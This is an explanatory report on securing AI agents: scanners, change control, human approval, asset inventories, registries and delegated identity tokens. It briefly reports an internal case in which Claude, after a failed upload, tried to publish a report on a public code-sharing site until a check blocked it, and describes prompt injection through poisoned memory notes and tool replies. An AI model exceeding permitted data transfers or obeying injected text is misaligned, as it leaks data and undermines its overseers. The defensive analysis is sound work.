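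Checking where data is going can help when the content doesn't show whether a transfer is safe. Anthropic explains that uploading the same code may be routine if it goes to a team's private repository and a leak if the repository is public, so its automated check looks at the destination. In one internal case, after a report failed to upload to a company drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and the check blocked the attempt. The Five Eyes agencies recommend data-loss prevention "specifically tuned" to agents' behaviour but do not explain what the tuning involves.

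### What a code scan finds

Agent Audit is an open-source scanner from the University of Southern California with rules written for agent software. Nian and colleagues, who include the scanner's three authors, report an archived scan of six open-source agent projects, among them OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scan produced 617 findings, 269 of which the scanner rated critical. Tool misuse, meaning tool functions that accept input from the model without validating it, accounted for 64% of the findings.

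A finding is a match with a rule, and someone still has to check whether it is a real flaw. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, so at least half of the critical findings were not. Most of the six projects came out of academic research and are therefore a poor guide to commercial products. In a much larger scan, USC's *agent-audit* reports 13,947 findings, 1,996 of them critical, across 18,899 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for agent skills.

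*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) tested its scanner on 22 samples containing 42 known vulnerabilities. It found 40 and raised six false alarms. The general-purpose scanners Semgrep and Bandit found 10 and 11, respectively, and neither found any of the flaws in MCP configuration.

That zero is limited evidence that Semgrep and Bandit are poor scanners. The paper explains that they treat the data files containing MCP settings as opaque, so they did not analyse those settings at all. The category also has only nine or ten flaws, depending on which of the paper's counts one uses, and the same researchers built both Agent Audit and the benchmark. Still, the result shows that a company relying on its usual scanner may have no check on which servers its agents trust or how much of the file system they can reach.

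Zhang, Nian and Zhao acknowledge that Agent Audit follows data only within a single function, has limited support for languages other than Python, and does not carry out injection attacks. Nian and colleagues add the more basic point that findings made before deployment do not prove that a violation will occur. A scan of the help-desk agent could show that it can send email without approval, but not whether tomorrow's email will contain an internal note, because that depends on what the model does with the text it receives.

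*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently reports similar conclusions about general scanners from a larger test. The researchers collected 446 published security flaws in OpenClaw. They wrote scanner rules for agent software using only the flaws published before April 2026, then tested the rules on the 217 published later. Semgrep's commercial version detected 21.7% of the later flaws on its own and 66.8% with the new rules. CodeQL, another widely used scanner, rose from 13.8% to 75.1%.

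The test used a generous standard, counting a flaw as detected if the scanner reported anything in a file that the later repair changed. On OpenClaw's current code, the two extended scanners produced 3,473 and 3,756 findings. The researchers checked 25 from each and judged three in each sample correct, or 12%. A team that installs such rules can expect to spend a lot of time on false alarms, although the narrower rules did better than the broad ones.

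Some flaws are hard for any pattern-based scanner to detect. For example, code with an incomplete list of blocked addresses looks the same as code with a complete one. The new rules detected at most half of these flaws. To find the rest, a scanner would need a statement of what the list should contain.

### Changes outside the code

Change control is based on the idea that a system will keep behaving the same way unless someone changes it. Companies therefore require a review before new code or settings go live, and keep the old version in case something goes wrong. An agent's behaviour also depends on its prompts, tool descriptions, model version and memory, any of which can change while the code stays the same.

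Changes to prompts and tool descriptions are fairly simple to control. A company can store the prompts and descriptions with its code and compute a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. It can then detect an altered description before the agent uses it. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), which proposes a way to list an agent's components and risks, found that many current agents lack control over prompt changes and do not hash tool descriptions. Agent Audit includes a rule that compares MCP settings with an approved baseline.

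Memory is harder to manage because the agent changes it as it works, and nobody will review every note the help-desk agent stores about a customer. The Five Eyes agencies recommend versioning and a way to return to known-good behaviour. But restoring last week's code will not remove a poisoned note, so the company also needs earlier copies of the memory. Restoring one of those copies will erase any useful notes the agent has made since.

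### When a person has to approve

Human approval is the usual safeguard against harmful actions that other controls miss. The framework can pause and ask the user before the agent does something that might be harmful. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show that users were careless.

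In a controlled experiment, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a programming session and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. The automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 89% of the same commands, though Anthropic had an interest in that comparison. The testers were not risking their own projects, so developers may do better on their own code, but they are unlikely to do well enough for approval to be a dependable barrier.

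Tiredness is only part of the reason. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems involving agents and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had switched off approval requests, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. In 31, users could not tell from the request what would happen. For instance, a request might show a command that runs a script, but not what the script does. Similarly, the help-desk employee can read the draft email but cannot tell from it that one sentence came from another customer's case.

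*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard that sends a reviewer five hundred actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because the reviewer stops paying attention. On this view, a company should reserve its reviewers' limited attention for the actions that matter most.

The Five Eyes agencies' advice fits that approach. They want approval for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, and they want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need it. People seem to scrutinize some requests more than others. Claude Code's users rejected only 3% of requests for a single action but 39% of the plans it presented for approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests requests should also show whether the user could undo the action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes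 changes to live systems themselves.

### Ordinary security or something new?

The Five Eyes agencies argue that organisations should manage agents within their existing security frameworks, not as a separate discipline. *Securing Agentic AI Systems* (Arora and Hastings, 2025) argues that existing AI frameworks, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, do not account for continuous, autonomous decisions. Its evidence is thin, because the paper reviews the literature, designs a seven-layer framework and validates it by matching the layers to MITRE ATLAS tactics. Many of the framework's controls, such as network segmentation and multi-factor authentication, are conventional.

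The OpenClaw flaws are better evidence, and they mostly support the agencies' view. The most common type, 77 of the 446, let someone bypass authorisation. The next most common were path traversal, which reaches files outside the permitted folder, and command injection. Security teams have dealt with all of these for decades. Zhang, Li and colleagues call them "ordinary software faults" and say the difference is the authority of the program that contains them, since a local agent can access the user's files and stored passwords.

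In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of security frameworks, the US Defense Department's AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Framework earned its highest score for covering attacks on the infrastructure beneath multi-agent systems, such as Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers. Established controls for configuration, access and network boundaries apply directly to this infrastructure.

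The case that conventional controls leave gaps is strongest where a control still applies to agents in name but rests on assumptions that don't hold for them. *SentinelAgent* (2026), a proposal for securing chains of delegation between agents, maps the steps in such a chain to 20 controls from SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies use. The catalogue therefore already has headings for much of what agents do. One of the 20, separation of duties, normally means that no person can complete a sensitive operation alone. *SentinelAgent* interprets it as requiring at least two agents for high-risk operations. But two agents that run on the same model and read the same poisoned text might well make the same mistake for the same reason, which two employees seldom do.

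A company could truthfully tell an auditor that it scans its code and requires staff to approve its agents' actions, even if, as in the tests, the scanner misses most of the flaws and the staff approve almost everything. Better rules enabled the existing scanners to catch much of what they had missed, which suggests that some of these controls need updating more than replacing.

The agencies concede much of this. They acknowledge that the tools for securing agents have gaps, that standards are immature, and that governance mechanisms for people do not always work for agents. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice would probably not let its help-desk agent read customer records. The agencies argue persuasively that the existing security team should do the work using its existing processes, but their critics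 are right that the catalogues still lack guidance on how to set several of the controls.

NIST plans to supply some of those instructions. In August 2025, it released a concept paper for a series of overlays to SP 800-53, each specifying which controls apply to one kind of system and how (NIST, 2025). On 20 October 2026, the project's name changed from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), because an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

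NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five proposed use cases, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. NIST describes the multi-agent case as several agents pursuing complex goals together with limited human supervision. As of 2 December 2026, the project's website had no draft of either agent overlay. Its only draft text was an annotated outline for predictive AI, which NIST issued in January for discussion before a first public draft. Nearly sixteen months after the concept paper, a federal agency that deploys an agent still has to work out for itself how SP 800-53 applies.

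## What does an asset inventory have to list?

A company can restrict, test and monitor only the agents it knows about. The inventory entry for the conventional help-desk program was short. It listed the server, the program and its version, its libraries, the database it reads and the person responsible for it. A security team could learn most of what it needed from that entry, because the program's behaviour changed only when someone installed a new version or edited its settings.

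An ordinary software inventory entry for an agent would list a server, an agent framework and some libraries. But two agents with identical software can do very different jobs. One might draft replies for an employee to check, while the other issues refunds on its own. The difference comes from their models, prompts, tools and permissions, some of which are not on the company's machines.

*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a list of parts can miss. A program of about 25 lines sets up a research agent that can search the web and an operations agent that can send email with approval. Anyone reading a list of each agent's tools would conclude that the research agent cannot send email. But the program lets the research agent hand work to the operations agent, and the two share memory. Text from a web page can therefore reach the email tool, with only the approval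 step in between.

AgentFlow reads a program's source code and draws a graph of these links. The graph shows which prompts, models, tools, memory and approval rules belong to each agent, and where control and data can pass between parts. In 5,399 real agent programs, it found 238 risks of untrusted input reaching a powerful tool. It needs source code written with a framework it supports, so it would not help a company that buys its help-desk agent as a finished product.

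### An entry for the help-desk agent

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes adding an agent's model weights, system prompts, initial memory contents and MCP servers to the usual list of software. *AgentRiskBOM* covers an agent's tools, the data it can reach, and its approvals, credentials, memory and audit evidence. In its technical standard for agentic AI, the Australian Government requires agencies to assign human accountability for decisions that result from these systems.

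An entry for the help-desk agent that draws on these lists might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Example entry | Change that should trigger a new review |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer support | The owner leaves, or another team takes over the agent |
| Model | Supplier, model name and exact version | The company or its supplier switches to another version |
| System prompt | Location and hash of the approved text | The hash changes |
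| Tools | Look up customer, track parcel, send email | A tool appears, or an existing one gets a new argument or description |
| MCP servers | Customer database (in-house), parcel tracking (delivery company) | A server gets a new version, operator or address |
| Skills | Guide to handling complaints, with version and hash | Someone adds or edits a skill |
| Memory | Case notes, kept for 90 days, which only this agent can write | The agent may store new kinds of data or keep them longer, or another agent gains write access |
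| Data connections | Customer files, order history, tracking replies | The agent gains a source, especially one that outsiders can write to |
| Permissions | Read the file for the current ticket, email that customer | Any permission becomes wider |
| Approval | An employee approves every email | The company removes or narrows the approval step |

A tool's name is not enough to identify it. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes 18 tools from different MCP servers that all send email through Gmail, with names such as "send_gmail_message" and "gmail_send_email". Developers had last updated some of the projects 15 days before data collection and others up to 480 days before. Across the tools studied, security alerts were often concentrated in only some of the tools that did the same job. Replacing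 one email tool with another should therefore trigger a review, even if the agent gains no new capabilities.

An inventory entry for an MCP server also needs more detail than one for an ordinary package. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) points out that the tool names, descriptions and parameters a server gives the agent directly affect what the agent plans and calls. The paper proposes recording these, along with which parameters are high-risk and where the server asks for validation or approval. In the help-desk example, the delivery company could rewrite the description of its tracking tool without changing any files on the help-desk company's machines.

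The entry can describe an agent's memory store and its rules, but listing the store's contents would not be useful. The Australian Government advises agencies to define what an agent may store, how long it may keep the data, and how someone can audit or purge it. Under the example entry, a decision to start storing payment details would trigger a review, but a new note about a customer would not. A poisoned note would not trigger one either, so the company needs another way to detect it.

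Each agent needs a listed owner because somebody has to carry out the reviews. If the head of customer support leaves and nobody takes over as owner, the agent will keep sending email under permissions that no one is responsible for checking.

A company that fully reviewed every change would soon exhaust its reviewers. Fixing a typo in the system prompt changes its hash, as does adding an instruction to offer refunds, but the new instruction needs more attention. *AgentRiskBOM* recommends a record that a team can compare between versions, sign, archive and attach to a release decision. Reviewers can then use the comparison to focus on changes that give the agent more authority.

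### Bills of materials, for software and for AI

Software suppliers already have a standard way to list a product's components, the software bill of materials (SBOM). It is machine-readable and includes the components inside other components. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, a company can search its SBOMs to see which of its products contain that library.

*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) sets out 17 data fields that the list should contain. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 29 July with agencies from 13 other countries. Nine of the fields describe the SBOM itself, such as its author, date and digital signature. The other eight give each component's name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash, hash algorithm and relationship to other components. Every new version of the software should have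 a new SBOM, and SBOM authors should state when they do not know a value or are withholding it.

These fields suit the help-desk agent's framework and libraries, but they may not capture its system prompt, because CISA allows SBOM authors to leave out files that are not code. Authors may include security-relevant files such as configuration files, so a supplier could list the prompt, but an SBOM without it can still meet the minimum. CISA acknowledges that AI systems may need additional fields but adds none, and refers readers to separate work by the G7.

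That work began with a concept paper, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2025). In May 2026 the group published a list of minimum elements (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency jointly led the project. The elements are voluntary and add to those in an ordinary SBOM. They fall into seven clusters: metadata, system-level properties, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators.

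Models and datasets account for 23 of the 50 elements. These include how a developer trained a model, where the training data came from and whether the data includes personal information. This information helps a company decide whether to trust a model, but the help-desk company has little control over most of it. A company that uses a model on its supplier's servers cannot calculate the model's hash. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says to record the hash as unknown when the model file is not accessible.

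Other elements describe the agent more directly. "System data flow" covers the outside services a system uses and the protocols its agents use to communicate. "Infrastructure software" includes the system's tools, and "security controls" can include defences against prompt injection. But there is no separate element for the system prompt, skills, memory or the person in the deploying company who owns the agent.

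The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also considered an element for a system's level of autonomy but left it out, although it recognised that autonomy matters to cybersecurity and could help people judge the impact of a compromise. It noted that jurisdictions may address autonomy in other ways, including through safety requirements. The omission is unfortunate for inventories of agents, because two help-desk agents might have the same parts even though only one needs an employee's approval to send email. A security team would want to know which agent can send email without approval.

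Companies write these lists in one of two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, and version 1.7 became an international standard in December 2025 as Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). CycloneDX supports a bill of materials for machine learning. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* explains how to record a model's identity, architecture, datasets, software, hardware, intended use and prompt templates. It also notes that developers do not always number models the way they number software. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, for example, the version may be a hash that identifies one revision of the model's files.

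According to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon*, the next version will let a company record an agent's "declared behavior", including the tools it may call and where it needs human approval. The same record can also hold its "observed behavior", meaning what the agent has done. OWASP planned to release the version in autumn 2026 and expected Ecma to approve it in December.

SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, is at a similar stage. Its current AI profile records a model's architecture, training, performance and dependencies, and a companion profile covers datasets, according to SPDX. In January, SPDX (2026) released a first candidate of version 3.1 for testing. The new version can describe online services, which matters for a hosted model or an MCP server that another company runs. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists agentic AI within the scope of the second candidate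 and reports that the number of relationship types rose from 59 to 76. The added types should make it easier to describe how parts connect, which an ordinary parts list leaves out.

Researchers have proposed their own formats in the meantime. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes an agent bill of materials but provides no working tool. Wang and colleagues generate theirs automatically from source code. *AgentRiskBOM* is probably the easiest to adopt, because a company keeps its SBOM for packages and its AI bill of materials for models, and adds a document that refers to both and records what authority the agent has over them.

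### Tools the agent chooses at run time

Even a complete entry lists only what an agent can use. Wang and colleagues explain that no one can predict a single sequence of calls from the code, because the model's output partly determines what happens next. AgentFlow's graph therefore includes every path the program permits. For the help-desk agent, the graph would show a path from the tracking reply to the email tool whether the agent took that path every day or never.

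An agent's inventory entry could be wrong a day after a reviewer approves it, even if nobody at the company has changed the agent. MCP lets a server add or remove tools while an agent is using it, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tools and agents can load new software packages as they run.

One solution is to stop the set of tools from changing. The Five Eyes agencies recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and regularly verifying that they are still secure. If the delivery company added a tool for redirecting parcels, the help-desk agent could not call it until someone approved it. The company would lose some of the convenience of discovering tools at run time. That seems a minor loss for an agent with three tools, but it would be greater for a research agent that is supposed to find new data sources by itself.

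An approved list of tools still doesn't show how the agent uses them, so CycloneDX plans to record both declared and observed behaviour. If the help-desk agent's declaration allows it to read only the current ticket's file, but the record shows that it opened four other files, a reviewer can see the discrepancy. Finding no discrepancy is weaker evidence, because the record covers only past runs.

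Sub-agents make the entry even harder to keep complete. If the help-desk agent starts one to write a draft, the company could list the type of sub-agent and the tools it may receive, but not each instance in advance. The logs would have to record which instances existed and what they did.

### A registry that can refuse access

A bill of materials describes an agent but does not stop anyone from running a different one. By contrast, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a registry that other systems check when deciding whether to grant access.

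The inventory starts with a registry that lists a separate identity for every agent, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates, and the roles the company has authorised for it. The help-desk agent's role might be to answer questions about orders, with access to customer files and outgoing email but not to refunds. When an agent requests a customer file, the database checks that the agent's identity is in the registry and that its role allows the request. The agencies recommend denying access to any agent or key that is not listed.

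They also recommend periodically checking the registry against the agents that are running. If an agent is running but not registered, somebody deployed it without approval or forgot to record it. A registered agent that nobody runs any more can also be a problem, because its credentials may still work. If the help-desk agent now has access to refunds, someone has to find out whether the company authorised the change or the registry is out of date.

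The agencies do not say how often to make this comparison. A nightly comparison would miss a sub-agent that exists for four minutes. A check at the moment of access could stop an unregistered sub-agent, but not if it used its parent's keys, because the database would treat it as the registered parent. The agencies address part of this problem by advising companies to prohibit unapproved delegation unless it has an explicit expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

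Third-party components also need a registry. The agencies warn of "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool or agent under a name close to a legitimate one. A registry of names alone would give little protection if a developer mistyped one, but recording the publisher, version and hash as well would give more.

Refusing unlisted agents works only on systems that check the registry. The help-desk company can make its own database and mail server do this, but it cannot make the delivery company do the same. It also has to finish the registry before it starts refusing agents, or it will cut off agents that its staff rely on. Some of those staff will then contact the security team, which will learn about the missing agents that way.

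### Finding agents that nobody registered

Suppose an employee signs up for an online agent and connects it to a work mailbox. The company never approved the agent, so it is not in the registry. It uses the employee's own access, so the mail server doesn't block it as an unknown user. Security teams call such systems "shadow" agents, after "shadow IT", the software that employees use without telling the IT department. Teams can look for these agents in several kinds of records, but each kind has gaps.

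The most obvious place to look for agents is the endpoint, meaning the laptop or server. Endpoint security software can list programs, browser extensions and running processes, and a search for MCP configuration files may reveal which tools an agent can reach. This works well for an agent a developer has installed locally, but it would miss the support employee's agent, which runs on its supplier's servers, and any agent on a personal computer. A home-made agent may appear only as an ordinary Python process.

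Network traffic can show which machines connect to model suppliers or known MCP servers. But encryption usually hides the content, so an employee chatting with a model can look much like an agent calling one. The online mail agent would again be hard to find, because its supplier's servers would contact the model and the mailbox without going through the company's office network. An agent that runs a model on the same machine creates no traffic to a model supplier.

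Reviewing access grants gives a security team the best chance of finding that agent. When the employee connected it to the mailbox, the mail system probably recorded that an outside application was given permission to read and send messages. The team can review these permissions along with service accounts and API keys, the secret codes that programs use to identify themselves. But a grant may not show that the application is an agent. If the supplier of an approved calendar program adds an agent to it, the company may see no new grant. An agent that works through the employee's logged-in browser may not need a new grant.

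Bills can reveal agents that technical searches miss, since somebody usually pays for the model. A finance department can look for charges from model suppliers and unexplained rises in cloud costs. It will not find agents that run on free accounts, are paid for with personal credit cards or come with an existing subscription. Invoices also tend to arrive weeks after an agent starts running. If several teams share one API key, the total won't show how many agents they run.

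Combining the records closes some of these gaps. A charge from a model supplier with no matching registry entry is a reason to ask the team that incurred it what the charge was for. None of the records show what the agent is for or who depends on it, so someone usually has to talk to the employee before deciding whether to register it or shut it down.

### How many agents and tools are there?

The best counts cover MCP servers in public marketplaces, where researchers can collect the listings automatically. Tang and colleagues published the largest count in October 2026. They gathered candidate marketplaces from earlier studies, community lists and public discussions, and selected 17 that varied in operator, region and subject. They collected 414,733 records, then used GitHub's API to exclude projects that were inaccessible, empty or only documentation, which left 368,754 listings.

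Removing duplicate listings left 124,267 unique servers with available source code, each of which had appeared about three times on average. Marketplaces also varied widely in quality. On AgentForge, a Czech marketplace, only 57 of 15,049 records passed the checks.

Earlier studies used smaller samples. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) chose five of 27 known registries, selecting large ones that displayed all their servers and accepted submissions from users. Four of the five were decentralised, and these listed 52,539 servers, 99.16% of them in public GitHub repositories. The study a year later counted more than twice as many servers, but it also searched over three times as many marketplaces, so the actual number of servers may have grown by less.

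*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined six markets and judged more than half of the listed projects to be invalid or of low value. Tang and colleagues excluded only about 11% of their records. The two results are compatible, since an abandoned prototype can have accessible source code and still be of little use, but a count depends heavily on which projects qualify. A company worried about what its staff could install would want to include the abandoned prototypes.

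The number of tools may matter more to an asset inventory than the number of servers. Tang and colleagues found that marketplaces rarely list a server's tools, and that developers often document them only in source code. The researchers therefore analysed the code in the seven most common programming languages and extracted 1,328,233 tool specifications from 110,482 projects, about 12 per project. A company that copied a server's marketplace listing into its inventory would often leave out everything an agent could do with that server.

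For skills, the Agent Audit scan of ClawHub gives only the number scanned on one marketplace, not an estimate of how many exist.

None of these studies measures how many agents companies run or how many are missing from their registries. A public listing may have no users or be installed at thousands of companies. The in-house server for the help-desk company's customer database, which gives the agent its most sensitive access, would not appear in any of the marketplaces.

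## Whose name goes on the action when an agent acts for someone else?

The help-desk agent's name in the inventory helps an investigator only if it also appears in the records of what the agent did. When the customer complains about the email, the investigator would probably start with the mail server's log, which shows the account that sent each message. If the agent worked through the employee's logged-in session, the log shows the employee's account. The entry looks the same as if the employee had written the email by hand, even though the employee typed four words and may never have read it.

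A company can avoid this by giving the agent a service account, which is meant for a program instead of a person. But if other programs already use the account, its name on an action doesn't show which program took it. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a team on a tight deadline that connects a procurement agent to the company's purchasing system through an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders outside company policy, contract renewals at outdated prices and changes to suppliers' bank details. Apart from the account name, the evidence is a mixture of chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs, none of which is enough on its own to show clearly what happened.

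Bradshaw's incident is hypothetical, but people do take the shortcut that led to it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August 2026, reports that giving agents one's own personal or work credentials has "quickly become a common pattern". The post draws on public comments and conversations with industry and gives no figures, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

### Three ways to send the same email

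Suppose the employee's account is called "m.ruiz" and the agent's is called "helpdesk-agent". The mail server's log would differ according to how the agent connects:

| How the agent connects | Actor in the log | On behalf of | Who could have sent the email, judging by the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the employee's login | m.ruiz | Blank | Ruiz, or any agent with Ruiz's login |
| With its own identity | helpdesk-agent | Blank | The agent, for any employee who uses it |
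| With its own identity and an on-behalf-of token | helpdesk-agent | m.ruiz | The agent, under authority from Ruiz |

Letting the agent use Ruiz's login is the quickest option to set up, and it lets the agent do everything Ruiz can do. It also undermines non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that someone cannot credibly deny an action. Ruiz cannot prove from the log that the agent wrote the email. Ruiz could also write a damaging email by hand and blame the agent, and nobody could disprove that from the log. NIST sees the same weakness in agents that run on a developer's computer under the developer's account.

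A company can end up with agents impersonating users again without choosing to. MCP has a feature called elicitation, which is used to ask a person for more information during a task. NIST warns that someone could use it to ask for a user's password, which would let the agent impersonate that user. MCP's rules warn against using elicitation to ask for sensitive information.

If the agent has its own identity, the company can give it fewer rights than any employee has and can shut it out without locking out Ruiz. But if forty employees use the agent, the log shows the same sender for every email it sends for them. The mail server and the customer database also cannot check the rights of the employee using the agent, so a trainee might use it to reach a file that the trainee could not open directly, which is the confused deputy problem again.

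An on-behalf-of token restores the missing name. A token is a piece of data, usually signed, that a program presents to a service in place of a password. OAuth, a widely used standard for such tokens, has a token exchange extension that distinguishes impersonation from delegation. An impersonation token identifies only the user to the service, while a delegation token lists the user as the subject and the agent as the actor. With a delegation token, the mail server can refuse the email unless both Ruiz and the agent have permission to send it.

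This works only if the receiving system records both names. A mail server with a single user field in its log will lose one of them, even if the token contains both. The customer sees whatever name the company puts on the "From" line, which is not evidence of who sent the message.

NIST favours giving agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) argues for this on the grounds that conventional identity systems assume long-lived human accounts, whereas agents are short-lived, update themselves and may act for many users at once. Acting for many users makes the token more important and easier to get wrong. An agent that serves forty employees at once needs the right token for each request, and if the framework mixes up two of them, the log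 will contain a properly signed entry with the wrong person's name.

### What the existing standards contribute

NIST's February 2026 concept paper starts from existing standards. Booth and colleagues consider five besides MCP, and each would apply at a different point between the help-desk agent's approval and its email.

Once approved, the agent needs accounts in the company's mail system and customer database. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) automates that work by giving systems a common way to create, update and remove identities. One instruction could then close both accounts when the company retires the agent. SCIM does not check who is logging in or what they may do.

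Once the agent is running, the database needs proof that the program asking for a file really is the help-desk agent. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* describes the procedure. The program sends an attestation service evidence about itself, such as its code image and the platform it runs on. If the evidence is valid, the service issues the program a short-lived identity document. This avoids storing a long-lived password in the program, where an attacker could steal it. However, the evidence covers the code and the machine, not the text the model has read, so a help-desk agent with a poisoned note in its memory would pass.

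The company must also confirm that the person typing the request is Ruiz. OpenID Connect does this with an identity token, which the company's sign-on system issues after Ruiz logs in. Booth and colleagues add that such tokens can also record consent and authorisation.

OAuth then handles access by specifying how a server issues the tokens that let a program use a service, and how the program delivers them. MCP already uses OAuth as the main way to authorise agents and follows the draft of version 2.1. A token might allow the help-desk agent to read customer files for ten minutes. Services accept many tokens from whoever presents them, so a thief's requests would appear in the log under the agent's name. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession reduces this risk by requiring the program to prove it holds a private key that matches the token.

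The company still needs a way to decide whether an agent may open a particular file for a particular employee. Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) represents users, objects, their attributes and the company's policies as a graph, and events can change the policy. The help-desk company could write a rule that lets the agent read a customer's file while that customer has an open ticket with Ruiz. The agent would lose access when Ruiz closed the ticket. This suits agents better than a permanent "support" role, and Booth and colleagues consider NGAC suitable for agents partly for this reason. NGAC also requires the company to keep accurate data about tickets, staff and files in a form the policy can use.

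All five predate today's agents, which supports NIST's view that companies can do much of this work now. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members include technology companies, banks and security vendors, was more cautious. In its reply to a separate NIST request, it described a gap between what people expect of identity systems for agents and what organisations have put in place.

### When one agent hands the work to another

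Suppose the help-desk agent gives the drafting to a sub-agent, and the sub-agent decides to look up the customer's previous orders. The sub-agent calls the MCP server, which queries the customer database. That one query involves an employee, two agents and a server.

The database's log may show very little of this. If the parent agent gives its token to the sub-agent, the two look the same in the log. If the MCP server connects to the database with its own password, the log shows only the MCP server, not the employee or either agent.

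Token exchange can preserve the whole chain, because each party trades the token it received for a new one that lists the current actor and nests the earlier actors inside. But under the standard, a service may consider only the user and the current actor when it decides whether to allow a request. The earlier actors are included only for information. The database could therefore serve a request that came through an agent whose direct request it would have refused. An investigator could identify that agent afterwards if someone had kept the token's contents.

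The sub-agent should also have fewer rights than its parent, because it needs one customer's file and has no reason to send email. Whether the new token is narrower depends on how the company configured the server that issues it. Traditional OAuth permissions are broad categories, such as "read customers". NIST points to an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that lets a program request much more specific permissions.

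Delegation is also harder to manage when tasks run long or cross company boundaries. If the sub-agent is still working after Ruiz has gone home, someone must have decided beforehand how long Ruiz's authority lasts. The delivery company has no particular reason to trust tokens from the help-desk company's sign-on system. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* includes both situations among its use cases, along with agents that delegate repeatedly and agents that act for several users.

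The concept paper asks how to handle delegation when an agent acts "on behalf of" someone, but it does not discuss chains of agents. Other groups are working on them, and NIST's August post names several of their efforts:

- Transaction Tokens would carry the details of an authorisation along a whole chain of calls, whether people or agents make them, and help ensure that rights shrink at each hand-over. The design is for calls inside one trusted domain, so it would cover the customer database but not the delivery company.
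- The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant would let a company's sign-on system vouch for Ruiz to another application, which could then issue its own token to the agent. It could help with the delivery company if that company agreed to trust the sign-on system.
- Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) extends the kind of program identity that SPIFFE provides to work that crosses several systems.

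A common standard for tracing delegation between agents is probably some way off. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has working groups for WIMSE and OAuth. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the IETF also held a session called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability at its 127th meeting, in San Francisco. The IETF uses such sessions to explore whether a topic needs a working group. WorkOS, which sells login and identity software, tells companies whose designs depend on deep chains of agents to "expect to pioneer".

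### Who was allowed to act, and who caused the outcome

Even a perfect chain of tokens would only partly answer the customer's complaint. It would show that Ruiz authorised the help-desk agent, which authorised a sub-agent to read the file. But suppose the email disclosed an internal note because the tracking service's reply contained an instruction to include one. The delivery company's text caused the disclosure, but the company would not appear in the delegation chain because it only supplied data and neither gave nor received authority.

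The same thing happens in the Five Eyes agencies' procurement case, where an on-behalf-of token on the fraudulent payment might name an honest employee who had started a routine purchase that morning. In the patching case, however, the token would help the log identify the right person, because the insider did make the request.

SpruceID, an identity company, argues that cryptographic attribution ensures that every action traces back to a responsible party, even when a prompt injection has manipulated the agent. That is true if "responsible" means the party that answers for the agent, but attribution does not identify the attacker. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, raises the related objection that the identity systems now being built will show who is requesting access but not whether to grant it. A reader's comment under NIST's August post describes how a similar problem could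 arise during a task: an agent can switch tools, delegate or find another data source, and every identity can be known and every authorisation valid while nobody can tell whether the work still matches what the user originally wanted.

Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions have told NIST they want records that clearly distinguish human intent from agent execution, so that an organisation can reconstruct a failure and assign responsibility for it. For the help-desk email, such a record would list Ruiz's four-word request, the sub-agent's query and the text of the email separately. This would show that Ruiz asked for a reply to the customer but not for the internal note.

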